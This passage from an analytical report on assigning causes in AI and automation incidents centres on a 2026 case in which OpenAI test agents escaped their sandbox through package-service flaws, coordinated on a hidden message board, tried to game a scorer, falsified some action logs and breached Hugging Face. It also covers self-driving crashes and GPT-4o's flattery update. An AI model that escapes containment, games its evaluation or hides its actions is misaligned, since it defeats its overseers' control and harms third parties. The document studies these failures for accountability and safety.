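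In a case of diffuse causation, twenty purchasing agents might each book an 8 a.m. delivery because that slot is cheapest, when the warehouse can unload only twelve lorries before the food spoils. Every booking is ordinary and permitted. If any one agent had chosen another time, nineteen lorries would still have arrived, so no single booking is a cause under the but-for test. At least eight agents would have had to book differently to prevent the loss. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, every booking is a cause, because each would have made the difference if exactly twelve other lorries had arrived, but the definition gives no reason to single one out.

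If a failure had no decisive step, an annotator following the instructions for Who&When would still have to name one agent. The annotator might pick the last agent to book, or one that had broken an unrelated rule by leaving out a reference number. The label would look like any other in the dataset, so nobody could tell from it alone that no step was decisive.

Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who will be accountable, for example by making a system's owner or whoever approves its actions responsible. This settles who is accountable for the spoiled food without requiring anyone to identify one booking as the cause. The company would still have to decide what to change, and the most obvious repair is a limit of twelve deliveries per slot, which does not correspond to any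 step in the agents' traces.

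## One incident, several reports: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The experts who label test failures all read the same kind of log and follow the same instructions, but after a real incident, the organisations involved write separate accounts, from different records and for different readers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left their test environment, coordinated with one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents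 were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

### The contributors

OpenAI published the fullest list of contributing causes on August 26, 2026, in a summary for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer technical report. The table sorts the causes by party.

| Party | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| The agents | They cheated on their tasks, shared what they found, and attacked systems that some of them recognised as off limits |
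| OpenAI's training and test designers | They rewarded some cheating during training, set tasks that may have had no solution, and ran the tests without the safeguards that customers' versions have |
| OpenAI's monitoring and response staff | They saw warning signs in May and June and let the work continue |
| The maker of outside software | Its package service, which gave the agents software they needed, had unknown flaws |
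| Users of Hugging Face and other services | They had left credentials where anyone could find them |
| Hugging Face | Its code for processing datasets had flaws |

The but-for test is harder to apply here than in the invoice case. OpenAI took the package service offline on July 5, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. According to Willison (2026), the service's maker, JFrog, listed eight vulnerabilities in the release notes for its repaired version.

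If the agents would have found another flaw in place of any one they used, no single flaw was necessary, and the test would not count any of them as a cause. It would likewise not count an assassin's shot as a cause of death if a backup would have fired instead. The flaws still mattered as a group, and so did the agents' persistence in looking for them.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI names four patterns in the agents' behaviour: *reward hacking* (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI also admits that it had not applied its usual safeguards to these internal tests and had responded poorly to early warnings.

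The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Before the incident, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

This doesn't prove that impossible tasks made the agents cheat. Agents may spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more computing power for reasoning were more likely to join the board.

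A task that no model has solved may still be possible, and some impossible tasks may have been counted as solved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the benchmark authors' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. If the same share applies to tasks, that is about 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so a model could pass an impossible task by getting the answer some other way.

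In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Each of these made the next more likely, although the phrase suggests that they coincided by chance. An agent stuck on an impossible task has a reason to look for help, and a persistent one has more time to find it.

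OpenAI describes a similar event in May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach for a training task. The agent left a note asking other agents to upload the file. That note was the first message on an earlier board.

### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI's two documents differ by one word on the missed warnings. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the public summary that they "should have".

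The technical report's "could" describes a counterfactual, and the summary's "should" adds a norm to it. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, readers of the summary will see the staff's inaction as more of a cause than readers of the technical report will. Both documents give the same facts, and their wording may differ only because different people drafted them.

OpenAI's account also makes it hard to say what the company knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. Yet after the service failed on July 4, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or realise how much the agents' communication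 mattered.

A reviewer who treats OpenAI as one party will conclude that it knew about the board and carried on. The company then resembles Kirfel and Lagnado's doctor who left the email about side effects unread. A reviewer who considers the leaders separately may compare them to the doctor whose email never arrived, and ask why nobody told them about the board.

### What the agents wanted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

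In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers. They kept going because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They hoped that records of other tests on Hugging Face would help them deceive the scorer.

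They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's public summary also describes this mistake.

Both motives count as reward hacking, but they suggest different fixes. Hiding the answers might stop an agent from copying them, but it wouldn't stop one that already has them and is worried about the scorer. Removing impossible tasks might help with both.

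The agents' conduct also shows how norms can conflict. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each target program, so attacking Hugging Face broke a rule. But joining the attack was statistically normal. METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes several that called the activity unethical or decided not to join. Because these refusals make it easy to imagine the other agents refusing too, a reviewer may name the agents' choices as the cause. A reviewer who focuses on the 90% may instead look for something the agents had in common, such as their training.

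### Hugging Face's "root vulnerability"

Hugging Face released the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who was running them. It identified the "root vulnerability" as two weaknesses in its own dataset-processing code, both of which it had since fixed.

Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI's training or monitoring as the cause, because it didn't know OpenAI was involved. Choosing its own code was also practical, since it could repair the code immediately.

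The company's list of repairs suggests that slow alerts also contributed by giving the agents more time. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company then improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. By then the company knew where the agents came from, and the new title reflected this. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, attributes the changes in the public account to changes in the evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so the two companies' accounts are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

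### An old mistake or a new kind of event

Several security specialists blamed the people who set up and monitored the tests. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams calls OpenAI's conduct "nothing short of negligence", because its security team knew agents were exploiting the package service but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again.

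In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that the test environment was badly designed because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. Horatau writes that security engineers have dealt with this problem for more than 30 years and now build such environments assuming that something will eventually get out. Dubach also thinks an explanation is weak if it mentions only the model, because security, tools and identity controls all surround the model.

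OpenAI, by contrast, calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The disagreement is partly about what to treat as normal. The agents' conduct was extraordinary compared with that of earlier AI systems, which makes it a strong candidate for the cause on the counterfactual account. But engineers expect any program that might be hostile to try to escape, and by that standard the weak environment stands out instead. A reviewer could accept OpenAI's whole timeline and still choose either baseline.

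Other critics thought OpenAI's explanation made the incident sound too ordinary. They argued that blocking each known form of cheating would not explain why the models kept trying to cheat. Before OpenAI's August report, Willison suspected that training was key to what went wrong.

The report gave this idea some support. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the agents' surroundings and serious unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had also trained while an earlier one existed. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't show that the same model would have behaved well if trained without a message board.

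Some early accounts focus on the model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and states that "No human directed the attack." Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites a headline reporting OpenAI's statement that its technology had "acted on its own". In the same article, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins dismisses OpenAI's first announcement as more public relations than an admission of fault.

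But describing the AI as the actor would not necessarily protect OpenAI. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's bank story chose on its own to commit the crime, participants rated its careless developer as at least as much of a cause as the AI.

### Scope as a form of selection

People can choose a cause only from the factors they know about, so whoever sets an investigation's dates, questions and access to records helps select the cause before the investigators have compared any factors.

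Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they examined came from July 7 or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had requested the benchmark question.

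The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. It also left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen, although METR had proposed that such investigations cover this question. The table shows how these limits affected the causes each account could include.

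| Possible cause | OpenAI | METR | Hugging Face on July 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' reasoning | Examined | Examined | Could see only their actions |
| Training | Examined | Out of scope | Unknown |
| Impossible tasks | Examined | Examined | Unknown |
| Missing safeguards | Examined | Out of scope | Unknown |
| OpenAI's response to warnings | Partly examined, with a review continuing | Out of scope | Unknown |
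| Hugging Face's code | Described | Described briefly | Named as the root vulnerability |

Someone who read only METR's report could conclude that the agents and the benchmark caused the attack, even if every sentence in it were true. The question about the benchmark was useful because impossible tasks seem to have mattered. But none of the questions covered whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents. METR openly lists what the report excludes, so a careful reader can allow for it.

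The starting date also affects which events an account includes. OpenAI told METR that it chose June 26 because that was when an agent first gained administrator access to the package service. That date is a sensible starting point for describing the break-in, but a poor one for explaining why the agents were inclined to break in. An account that begins on May 12, with the note asking for a missing file, includes the training and the team that noticed a message board in late May, while one that begins on July 7 omits both.

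OpenAI also limited the scope of its own technical report, concentrating on technical lessons and leaving its handling of such incidents to a separate review. Readers therefore learn that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test on June 27, but not why. Many of the Hong Kong hospital reports had the same gap.

METR narrowed the records further after obtaining them. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to find the important passages.

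METR warns that these assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One assistant described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. People may therefore judge the cause from events that an AI has already filtered. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some records of their actions in about 7% of them, though the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests.

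### Three tests applied to the reports

Nobody can apply the test of irrelevant details to the published reports, because each exists in only one version. The agents took individual names and sometimes described the group as a "swarm". OpenAI could apply the test by, for example, replacing these names with numbers in some reviewers' copies of the record.

OpenAI's report does fairly well at covering the factors whose removal would prevent a recurrence. The company plans stronger isolation, wider monitoring, changes to training and clearer rules about who can stop a test. It also plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which is useful because OpenAI admits it cannot easily ensure that every training task is solvable.

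The new rules might not have changed the June 27 decision to let the test continue. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, and staff worked out much of what was happening, but the new rule would have stopped the test only if someone had classed the alert as one of the most severe. Outsiders don't know why staff let the test continue, so they can't tell whether staff would have classed it that way.

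Hugging Face's disclosure also does reasonably well, because the company fixed its own code and advised users to replace their access tokens. METR does not present its report as a complete account of the causes, and the report would fail if someone treated it as one.

Some of the wording could mislead readers about how the attack happened. METR's evidence suggests that many of the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face anyway. Someone who learns only that the agents were looking for solutions online might think that having the answers would have stopped them. Similarly, people had seen the agents' message board and let the test continue, but someone who reads that no human directed the attack might not guess this. Whether readers actually draw these conclusions would need testing.

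### Access, purpose and interest

These differences do not prove that anyone was biased. Hugging Face left OpenAI out of its first account because it lacked the information. METR concentrated on the agents because it had agreed to answer questions about them. IANS was writing for security staff, who can use advice about monitoring but cannot retrain OpenAI's models.

The companies' interests may also have influenced their explanations. OpenAI would look better if the cause was a rare combination of events rather than a predictable failure. Hugging Face had a reason to stress OpenAI's role, since its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources and for the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

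METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and commented on its emphasis and tone. METR writes that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It still stands by its conclusions and says it disclosed every important removal in the report.

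Self-interest doesn't fully explain which causes the companies named, because OpenAI published the warnings its staff had missed and Hugging Face named a fault in its own code. The case therefore illustrates causal selection well, but it can't show whether broken norms distorted anyone's judgement, because there is no comparison case in which the same people acted under different rules.

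## Causes named in official investigations and AI incident records

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI and METR agreed on which questions the investigators would answer. A 1974 law requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the probable causes of the accidents it investigates. The NTSB investigated a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Several other bodies examined a later crash in San Francisco. Both crashes resemble AI incidents because a machine, its developer and people outside the company all contributed to the harm.

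### One probable cause in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator once a crash was imminent. The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

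The NTSB sorts causes into a "probable cause" and factors that contributed.

| Rank | What the NTSB named |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | The operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her |
| Contributing factors | Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised operators ineffectively and did too little about complacency, all because of its inadequate safety culture |
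| Further contributing factors | Herzberg, whom drugs had impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing |

The operator's inattention probably passes the but-for test, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. Other factors may pass it too. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, reduced the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed operators using their phones.

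The operator broke a prescriptive norm by using her phone in a moving car, which she knew Uber banned. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people relax their supervision of a machine that usually works well. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that she had glanced at the phone 23 times in the last three minutes and had made the same trip safely 73 times before.

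Herzberg broke Arizona law too by crossing where she did, so rule-breaking cannot fully explain why the NTSB ranked the operator's conduct above hers. The operator also had the last good chance to prevent the crash, and preventing crashes was her job. A single case can't show how much each of these mattered to the ranking.

Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls the NTSB's choice "highly surprising". The board accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation, but named the person monitoring it as the probable cause.

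The board's six recommendations followed a different order. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. The board did not tell operators to pay more attention, though in some recommendations it asked for better checks on whether they were attentive. If people name a cause mainly to identify what to correct, as Hitchcock and Knobe argued, the probable cause and the recommendations should match more closely than they do here.

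### Four headlines from one report

News outlets then made a further selection from the NTSB's list. AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* (2019) kept only the probable cause. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* put Uber first, and The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019) named both the company and the driver.

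The articles also changed the meaning of the ranks. ISHN described the operator's inattention as the "immediate cause", which suggests that it came last rather than that it mattered most. It also quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* listed the pedestrian, the owner, the operator and the regulators as "probable causes", which removed the difference in rank.

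The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Someone who reads only "distracted driver caused" would not know this. A prosecutor separately found that Uber was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*.

### Two collisions in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise taxi hit her too. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

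The police investigated the crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. The California DMV (2023) had to decide whether Cruise's cars could stay on the road. Cruise also had to describe the defect to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023).

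| Who | What they treated as the cause or the failing |
|---|---|
| Police | The Nissan's driver was "most at fault", though the pedestrian had also broken traffic law |
| Quinn Emanuel | The accident would not have happened but for the Nissan; Cruise's leaders brought the suspension on themselves |
| Exponent, on the taxi hitting the woman | The Nissan threw her into the taxi's path; the taxi's failure to anticipate this contributed |
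| Exponent, on the dragging | The taxi's software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side |
| California DMV | The taxi moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise failed to disclose this |
| Cruise's recall report | The collision detection software could choose to pull over when it should have stayed still |

Most of these answers are compatible, because they explain different events. The taxi would not have hit anyone without the Nissan, or dragged anyone without the decision to pull over. Investigators who treat the evening as one accident can name the Nissan's driver as the cause and never explain the dragging. Exponent avoided this by giving a separate cause for each stage.

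In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls Quinn Emanuel's but-for claim "narrowly true". A robotaxi has to respond sensibly to other people's mistakes, so Koopman considers it more useful to ask what the taxi could have done after the Nissan hit the woman.

According to Exponent's figures, the taxi could have avoided the woman completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when she had just landed in its lane. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, in view of the taxi's cameras. The taxi therefore had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to start braking in time. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the taxi had reacted to that impact.

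One reason for this caution is Exponent's comparison with human drivers. Exponent estimated that a driver surprised by a hazard at night needs two to three seconds to react and a little over one second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But companies often promote self-driving cars for their fast reactions, and by that standard the late braking looks abnormal.

Koopman objects that Exponent judges the taxi by different standards at different times, treating it sometimes as a highly capable robot, sometimes as an immature one, and sometimes as a reasonable human driver. The choice of standard matters here as it does when reviewers compare a payment agent with either its own record or that of human clerks. In the dragging, the taxi falls short of the human standard, because Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate.

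Koopman also identified an earlier possible cause. The taxi had accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Neither Exponent's stated causes nor the recall covers this acceleration.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road, then closed it in its *ODI Resume* (2025), citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had gone out of business. The recall concerned what the cars did after a collision, so the remedy would have kept the taxi still after it hit the woman but would not have made it approach her more slowly.

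### Cruise's own choice of cause

Quinn Emanuel's report also describes how Cruise's leaders chose a cause on the first night. Early news stories blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had not mentioned it. Cruise had a 14-second video that contradicted these stories, and its leaders focused almost entirely on correcting them. One executive suggested starting meetings with regulators by showing a short clip to "establish clear fault of human driver".

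The video that Cruise showed to journalists omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise employees knew about the dragging that night, but more than 100 knew the next morning, before the company briefed officials. Cruise then continued to give the media the same incomplete account. Its claim about the Nissan was correct, but anyone who took it as the full explanation would have had little reason to ask what the taxi did next.

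In a second order, the California DMV cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information. It therefore treated the incomplete account of the crash as a separate failing that put the public at risk.

Cruise paid for both outside reports, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible. Stanford CIS (2024), from a research centre at Stanford Law School, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Exponent still named a fault in Cruise's software as the root cause of the dragging.

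### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes more blame than their control justifies. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blamed operator protects the reputation of the automated system.

Elish's main examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported "human error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, and the instruments the operators relied on gave misleading readings. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

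The Tempe crash, which Elish uses as an opening example, partly fits the idea. The NTSB ranked the operator's lapse above the decisions that had left her alone with a task people do badly, and the prosecutor cleared the company. But she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have put the phone away and got the information she needed by watching the road. The NTSB also described Uber's failings at length and addressed its recommendations to institutions.

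The San Francisco crash fits this pattern less well. The taxi was empty, and remote staff connected only when it was already pulling over, so no operator was in a position to take the blame. Early news stories blamed the driverless car. Cruise's leaders directed attention to the Nissan's driver, who had no connection to Cruise and had in fact hit the woman and fled. The state still suspended Cruise's permits.

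The two crashes suggest that a moral crumple zone needs a person with a formal duty to step in. They cannot be used to estimate how often operators take the blame, and Elish chose examples to explain the idea rather than to measure how common it is.

### Causes in 114 accident reports

In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson used the NTSB's 114 major accident reports from 1996 to 2004 to test two common beliefs, that human error causes most accidents and that investigators stop once they have found someone to blame. Working separately, each sorted every probable cause and contributing factor into categories. The ranges below give their two sets of results.

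| Category | Share of all causes named | Share of reports naming at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 31–32% | 59–67% |
| Organisations | 49–50% | 77–83% |
| Equipment | 16–17% | 41–46% |
| Other | 2–3% | 8–11% |

Only 15 or 16 reports named individuals but no organisation, while 33 to 40 did the reverse. Holloway and Johnson conclude that both beliefs are false for these investigations. They do not extend this conclusion to the NTSB's shorter reports or to other investigators.

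How common human error seems depends partly on what people count. In the 21 highway reports, human error made up about a third of the causes but appeared in about 70% of the reports. Landsberg wrote in the Tempe report that more than 90% of all crashes are typically related to driver error. That figure covers everyday collisions as well as the few that receive a major investigation, so it could be right without contradicting Holloway and Johnson.

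Their highway figures also show a pattern they do not discuss. Human error made up 43% to 45% of the probable causes but only 17% to 22% of the contributing factors, while company failings made up 16% to 24% of the probable causes and 27% to 30% of the contributing factors. An analyst who counted only probable causes would find human error about twice as prominent as one who counted only contributing factors. Tempe, where the operator ranked first and Uber second, therefore resembles earlier highway cases.

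The pattern comes from a small number of reports and doesn't prove bias, since drivers may have contributed more than companies did. But it suggests that forms with room for secondary causes collect more information about organisations than forms that allow only one cause.

Even careful counting of causes involves judgement. In one case, the NTSB attributed a crash to a truck driver's "inability to stop" because of badly maintained brakes. One of the two researchers recorded a human error, while the other thought the board had not accused the driver of any error. In another case, a bus company and its parent company had both failed to supervise drivers. One researcher counted this as two causes, though it could as easily have been counted as one. The researchers' totals were still similar, which suggests that they sorted the causes fairly consistently. But they were classifying what the NTSB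 had written, so their agreement is no evidence that the NTSB had chosen the right causes.

### What AI incident records ask for

AI incident reporting is much newer than accident investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the state of reporting in 2025, when new laws such as the EU's AI Act were starting to require it. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and carry out a "root cause analysis", but the EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis or what information to use. The final code and later guidance may differ.

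The draft's requests for a chain of events and a root cause could produce different answers. The chain can include the fraud, the forwarding, the permission and the payment, but a writer asked for a "root cause" may pick only one. A company could satisfy both requests by describing all four events and then blaming the employee. Regulators would need the chain to judge whether the choice of root cause was reasonable.

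The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, such as injury or property damage. The invoice fraud and both car crashes would probably qualify. Reviewers can apply this definition without deciding whether the AI was the main cause, so a count of AI incidents can include harms caused mainly by something else.

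The AI Incident Database and similar collections rely on voluntary reports and mostly public information. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, and do not systematically record what an analyst needs to identify causes. Database entries can also repeat a journalist's choice of cause. An editor who had read only AZPM's headline about the Tempe crash would probably file it under human error, while one who had read only ISHN's might file it under company failings.

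### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues propose a format that covers three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are failures by the agent to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

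In the invoice example, a reviewer might record that the payment agent's instructions never mentioned a supplier check (system), that the agent received a false invoice and had wider payment powers than it needed (contextual), and that it mistook the invoice for genuine (cognitive). Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as closest to the harm but see them as results of system and contextual factors. A reviewer who follows the format therefore has a reason to keep looking after finding the agent's mistake.

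The format also links each possible cause to evidence. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies using agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools. An investigator could then check whether the supplier policy was in the agent's instructions instead of guessing from its behaviour.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company later wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have caused the problem in combination. An incident form with room for only one cause would have required OpenAI to pick one of these changes, even though they may have done harm only together.

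But the categories describe causes from one agent's position, which is a problem when an incident involves several agents and people. The mail agent's decision to forward the invoice is a cognitive error by the mail agent and a contextual factor for the payment agent, so an analyst could count it twice. The employee's decision appears as "excessive tool access", which gives little information about who granted the access or why. Ezell and colleagues accept that categories can overlap and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a repair. This is sensible for one investigation but makes totals from many investigations harder to compare.

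### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a postmortem format that sorts causes by their role in the incident. Wu runs a personal assistant built from language models and about 40 scheduled jobs. For each incident, reviewers had to complete the postmortem before fixing anything. They had to identify a *trigger* (the event that started the incident), an *amplifier* (the design flaw that spread it) and a *concealer* (whatever was missing that would have revealed it sooner). They also had to draw the full causal chain and explain why the incident happened then and not before.

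In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the assistant expected news. A language model read the page and wrote a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, which the assistant sent to Wu. The original error would be the trigger, the bug that passed it to the model would be the amplifier, and the lack of any check for telling error messages from news would be the concealer.

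The concealer is the most useful addition, because people can easily overlook an absence, like Mill's missing sentinel. Wu reports that incidents stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and that a person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu therefore recommends that Ezell and colleagues' format also include how long a failure stayed silent and who noticed it.

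The invoice case would fit this format, with the fraud as the trigger, the broad permission as the amplifier and the missing supplier check as the concealer. But the mail agent would then have no obvious place, and a reviewer could also call the unchecked payment an amplifier. The three categories let reviewers name more than one cause, but reviewers still have to choose what goes in each.

Wu's evidence for the format comes from 22 incidents in one system. Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, which partly explains why concealers appear so often. Wu and an AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude, operated the system, wrote the postmortems and classified the incidents, with no independent reviewers. Nobody has compared the format with a single box on the same incidents, so we don't know whether it makes findings more accurate or only longer.

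Wu's repairs give another reason to look beyond the named cause, since each one dealt with a known fault but left the general weakness in place. In a review of 15 incidents, the system's automatic rules had prevented none of them. The rules Wu added afterwards could stop 87% of them from recurring. Yet silent failures kept appearing in new forms at a roughly constant rate.

### Counting causes that people selected

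Anyone who counts causes in incident records is counting the combined result of two things:

reports that name a factor = incidents to which it contributed × share of those in which reviewers name it

Suppose that, of 100 incidents, broad permissions contributed to 80 and skipped checks contributed to 40. If reviewers named permissions as the cause in a quarter of the 80 and skipped checks in three-quarters of the 40, the database would list 20 incidents under permissions and 30 under skipped checks, although permissions contributed to twice as many.

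Selection can also create a false trend. If companies then banned broad permissions but employees kept granting them, reviewers might start to name permissions in 60% of the incidents that broad permissions contributed to. The number of incidents attributed to permissions would rise from 20 to 48 with no change in what employees or agents did. These numbers are invented, but the experiments on broken norms give a reason to expect a shift in this direction.

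A category can also obscure what the reviewer thinks caused an incident. Wu filed four incidents under "chained hallucination and fabrication", which sounds like a fault in the language model. But Wu thought that in all four the model had behaved as its training would lead one to expect, and that the surrounding system had given it bad information. Wu had first sorted the incidents by the component that failed, then switched to sorting them by how the error escaped notice. The two schemes would produce different statistics from the same 22 incidents.

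Blank fields are a simpler problem. Cruise's recall report, which covers 950 vehicles, explains over several paragraphs how the software misjudged the collision, but the box headed "Description of the Cause" contains only "NR", for "not reported". A program that collected only that box would record no cause.

Counts of selected causes can still show which explanations an organisation tends to accept, and a factor that reviewers name repeatedly deserves a closer look. If the form, the rules and the reviewers have stayed the same, a sudden increase in a factor's count may reflect a real change in the incidents. But to estimate how often a factor contributes, a database needs a separate yes-or-no entry for that factor in every incident, whether or not the reviewer thinks it was the cause.

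Even then, the database would cover only cases that went wrong. If 80% of agents in incidents had broad permissions, and so did 80% of all other agents, the figures would give no evidence that agents with broad permissions had more incidents than agents without them. Each permission might still have been necessary for its particular loss.

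## Rerunning agents to test a causal claim

Because AI agents are software, a company that has kept the right records can sometimes restart them from the same point, change one thing and see whether the harm still occurs. Investigators of other accidents usually have to estimate what would have happened. After the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB had to estimate what an attentive operator would have done, because it could not repeat the evening with her phone switched off.

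### The invoice, a hundred times over

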